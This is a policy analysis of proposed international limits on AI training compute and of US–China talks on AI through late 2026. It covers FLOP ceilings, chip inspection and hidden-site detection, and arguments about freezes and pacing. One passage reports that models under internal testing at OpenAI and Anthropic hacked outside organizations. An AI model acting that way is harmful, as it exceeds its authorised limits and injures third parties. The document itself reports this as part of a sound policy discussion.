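Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector at the facility would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers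 safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Existing models could stay in use. Many have public weights, so no government could recall them. But developers could train any existing model with no more than 10²³ additional FLOP. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 used an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times this limit.

Developers could still improve models somewhat under the limit on further training. Epoch AI found that some powerful post-training techniques use less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is less than 10²³ FLOP, so a developer could apply such a technique without breaking the limit. The approved list might prevent this, but it wouldn't cover better prompts, which leave a model's weights unchanged.

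The drafters would also ban research into better training methods. They acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because efficiency gains would otherwise weaken the cap. They also worry about a sudden breakthrough, or a new kind of AI that needs far less compute. Governments would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. The drafters think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

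The director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. The veto protects both countries from a hostile technical body, but both must also agree to any lasting reduction in the ceiling. A country whose methods were improving faster than its rival's would have a reason to refuse.

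### What the ceilings assume about returns

These proposals assume that AI capability will keep growing, since a ceiling would prevent very little if it had already reached a plateau. *Keep the Future Human* has a subtitle about closing "the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do people's mental work in general. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP serves that purpose only if larger runs could produce something that smaller ones can't. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* aims to build a "pause button", which is useful only if AI would otherwise keep advancing.

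*An International Agreement* explicitly assumes that returns to compute have not flattened. It lists the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the deal's drawbacks, and that loss would be negligible if they had. The drafters justify the loss by arguing that governments should not accept even a 10 percent chance of human extinction. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training it would take to make a model dangerous, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. Unlike McNamara's analysts, who asked how many warheads would be useful, they ask how much compute would be safe.

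The idea that current AI is good enough plays a small part in the draft agreement. Countries could keep using the models they have, so anyone happy with today's AI would lose little. That makes the agreement easier to accept, but it isn't the reason for having one.

A state that wanted more capability would also care a great deal about which ceiling was chosen. By the loss formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, a state under the lowest ceiling would have almost three times as much avoidable prediction error as a state under the highest.

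Diminishing returns would have mixed effects on a proposal to limit AI because of its dangers. Accepting a ceiling would mean giving up less, but if capability stopped rising, so would many of the risks the ceiling is meant to prevent. Conditions for a deal would be best if governments expected little military or economic benefit from the next generation of models but still feared losing control of it. None of the evidence on scaling shows that the benefits would shrink while the dangers remained. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, is both an advantage and a threat.

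### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. Under *An International Agreement*, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. They would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

At the declared sites, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared calculations to check the results. They could also require slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so a site with slow connections could run models but not train large ones. This distinction may become less useful as developers do more reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers. If inspectors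 couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the site would have to switch them off.

Chips that securely report their own use could eventually make much of this unnecessary. The drafters expect the best versions to take two to five years to develop.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. Under the proposal, the council could also limit annual production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement.

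The weakest part of the system is finding chips that are already hidden, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that perhaps a million chips would stay unaccounted for.

Satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. Electricity records also become less useful at smaller sizes, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100s. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to, inspectors could not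 rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

The ceiling determines how small a site inspectors have to find. Under the draft agreement's assumptions about chip speed, a developer that wanted to reach each ceiling in six months would need the following:

| Ceiling | H100s needed | How easy the site would be to find |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 64 | Very hard, because it would fit in a container |
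| 10²⁵ FLOP | 640 | Hard, because it would look like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 64,000 | Fairly easy, unless the owner took care to hide it |

A low ceiling is much harder to verify than a high one, but it leaves a wider margin of safety, because a high ceiling allows models that may already be dangerous.

The 10,000-chip limit for satellites comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, or whether either would admit inspectors who might learn military secrets.

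### What a freeze does to the leader and the follower

American developers have the strongest models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, quoted in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, said most people once put the gap at about seven months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a seven-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks almost four times as long.

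An invented example shows what a freeze would cost each side. It uses a leader whose models have a 27-hour horizon and a follower seven months behind, and compares them with two cases in which horizons cannot exceed 30 hours:

| Situation | Horizons under a freeze, leader and follower | Horizons a year later without one | Cost of the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns continue | 27 and 7 hours | 270 and 70 hours | 243 and 63 hours |
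| Both are near the maximum | 29 and 27 hours | Almost 30 hours each | 1 and 3 hours |
| Only the leader is near the maximum | 29 and 7 hours | Almost 30 hours each | 1 and 23 hours |

Flattening returns make a freeze easy to accept only once both sides have reached the plateau, because neither then gives up much. If returns continue, both give up a lot, and the follower stays at about a quarter of the leader's horizon. If only the leader has reached the plateau, it gives up almost nothing, while the follower loses the chance to catch up. The follower would then suspect that the leader wanted the freeze to protect its lead.

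*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Simon Goldstein, October 2026) starts from China's likely objection to a freeze and argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal, and then drop the threat in exchange for an agreement on the pace of development.

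The Soviet Union supports the first part of this argument, because it accepted a freeze on missile launchers only after it had caught up. Japan is a counterexample, because in 1922 it settled for 60 percent of the American battleship tonnage when an unlimited race would probably have left it further behind. A freeze would also keep the follower closer in the AI example if returns continue, with a gap of 20 hours instead of 200 hours a year later. A Chinese government that expected the gap to widen might prefer a freeze, while one that expected to catch up would refuse. Japan later left its treaty, though, so a follower's consent may not last.

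The United States could most obviously throttle China's AI development by restricting its access to chips. If this works, China falls further behind and has more reason to reject a freeze at current levels. The threat of throttling could help only if Washington were willing to lift the restrictions as part of a deal and let China close some of the gap. This leverage may also decline over time. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably "many years behind".

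A common ceiling could narrow the American lead over China more than a freeze would. If both countries could train models with up to 10²⁷ FLOP, China could eventually reach the ceiling, and the United States would lose the part of its lead that comes from larger training runs. A ceiling far below the frontier works more like a freeze. *An International Agreement* lists the loss of the American lead as a drawback of its draft. But under the draft, the United States could keep running its existing models and China could not legally train new ones to match them, so China might reasonably conclude that the draft would preserve that lead.

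### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect an arms control agreement to favor China. They argue that American companies would obey it because US courts enforce the law, whereas the Communist Party would let its own companies break it. China is behind in both models and chips, so an agreement that slowed everyone else while China tried to speed up would help it catch up.

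This seems to contradict Salib's argument, but the two rest on different assumptions. A freeze that both sides obey keeps the follower behind. A freeze that only the leader obeys lets the follower overtake it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about verification, and Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is almost impossible. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no visible change for an inspector to find. (By their own account, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and they edited it.)

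Their example is a good objection to rules about how people use AI but a weaker one to a ceiling on training, because inspectors would have to know only how much compute went into the model, not what people later asked it to do. Dodge and Hochberg reply that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are no more suited to inspections or ceilings. They are right about weights and talent, but large groups of chips are much easier to find than either.

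Their own policy also depends on monitoring chips. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, including those that have already left American control, as well as manufacturing tools and access to foreign data centers. To show how badly current controls work, they cite Singapore's February 2025 charges against three men over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organizations trying to rent restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can't track chips well enough for a treaty, export controls will have the same problem. But Washington can impose controls without Beijing's consent, and if smuggling weakened them, the United States would still be under no restriction of its own.

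Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about but did nothing to stop. The Soviet Union, they argue, had a very poor record of keeping its agreements. These cases show that detecting a violation isn't enough if nobody is prepared to respond. They don't show that limits always fail, and Dodge and Hochberg leave out the missile ceilings that the superpowers largely kept.

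Some opponents of a ceiling disagree with its supporters mainly about which danger is worse. They consider falling behind China the greater risk, so they think the United States should go as fast as possible. They expect more capable AI to keep adding to a state's power. Evidence of a plateau would weaken their case too, because a lead would then be worth less.

### The case for pacing

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues for a more modest kind of agreement. The think tank published it in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed two incidents in July in which models they were testing internally had hacked outside organizations. Both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed a letter asking the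 US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Pacing means slowing development enough for methods of control to keep up. The think tank proposes no ceiling in FLOP. It wanted the two governments to take five steps in September:

1. set up an emergency channel for AI safety problems;
2. define what counts as a genuine security threat;
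3. create a working group on pacing and set a date for it to meet;
4. declare that both countries should share research on keeping AI under control;
5. issue a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control.

The argument relies on self-interest and does not require either country to trust the other. Chinese leaders want above all to stay in power, and an AI system that escaped human control could threaten that. They probably think they can manage their own companies and worry more about an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. They would then benefit from slower development in the United States even if more capable AI remained very valuable to them.

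Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank notes that his objection depends on what China does, so Chinese cooperation might change his mind. But the Chinese could make the same argument about the Americans, and readers couldn't tell from either statement whether the speaker wanted a pause.

In a post, the state broadcaster China Central Television set out conditions. It asked for a distinction between a genuine security threat and "merely technological competition", and for the United States to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. A shared definition of a security threat would be a useful start, but it would be hard to write for cyber capabilities, because a model that can break into other countries' systems is both a security threat to everyone and a competitive advantage to its owner.

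Pacing is easy to support because companies and governments can endorse it without saying how much they would slow down or how anyone could verify it. A ceiling in FLOP would at least give inspectors something to measure. The think tank responds that the two countries need to talk before they can agree on a number. That is reasonable, but the United States and the Soviet Union spent years talking before SALT while their arsenals kept growing.

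A group at Tsinghua CISS, a center for security studies in Beijing, suggests starting with an easier problem, the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other nonstate actors. Both governments could cooperate on this without limiting their own models, so success would be little evidence that they were ready to accept a ceiling.

### What the United States and China have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed to limit training compute, chips or AI capability. They have agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for emergencies and, according to Bessent, to keep people involved in military decisions.

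The United States and China reached their first concrete understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The two governments had also met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to a lack of officials with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. It warns that support from leaders, without an organization beneath them to do the work, produces "a channel, not a process".

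President Trump discussed AI guardrails with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange from around that time, in which its writer told a Chinese counterpart that the superpowers took more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark can't represent a government's view, but it suggests that Americans who cite the SALT arms control talks as a reassuring precedent may remind the Chinese side that the Soviet Union lost the Cold War.

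The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that when Xi visited the White House later that month, he called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists among the visit's results a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Berkowitz explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred term for AI in general.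 The governments did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

This was a partial success when measured against the think tank's five steps. The governments agreed on the emergency channel and set a date for further talks. Xinhua's list of eight outcomes includes no definition of a security threat, no commitment to share safety research and no mention of pacing.

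Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but did not define it. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own and that humans should always take part in such decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work.

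A rule that keeps people in charge of military decisions restricts how states use AI, not how capable it becomes. Both countries can follow it and still build the largest models they can afford, so accepting it gives little indication of whether either thinks its AI is capable enough. The rule would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

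Both governments' other actions suggest they still want more computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. China is spending heavily to replace the chips it can't buy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariffs and the trade truce to be on the agenda.
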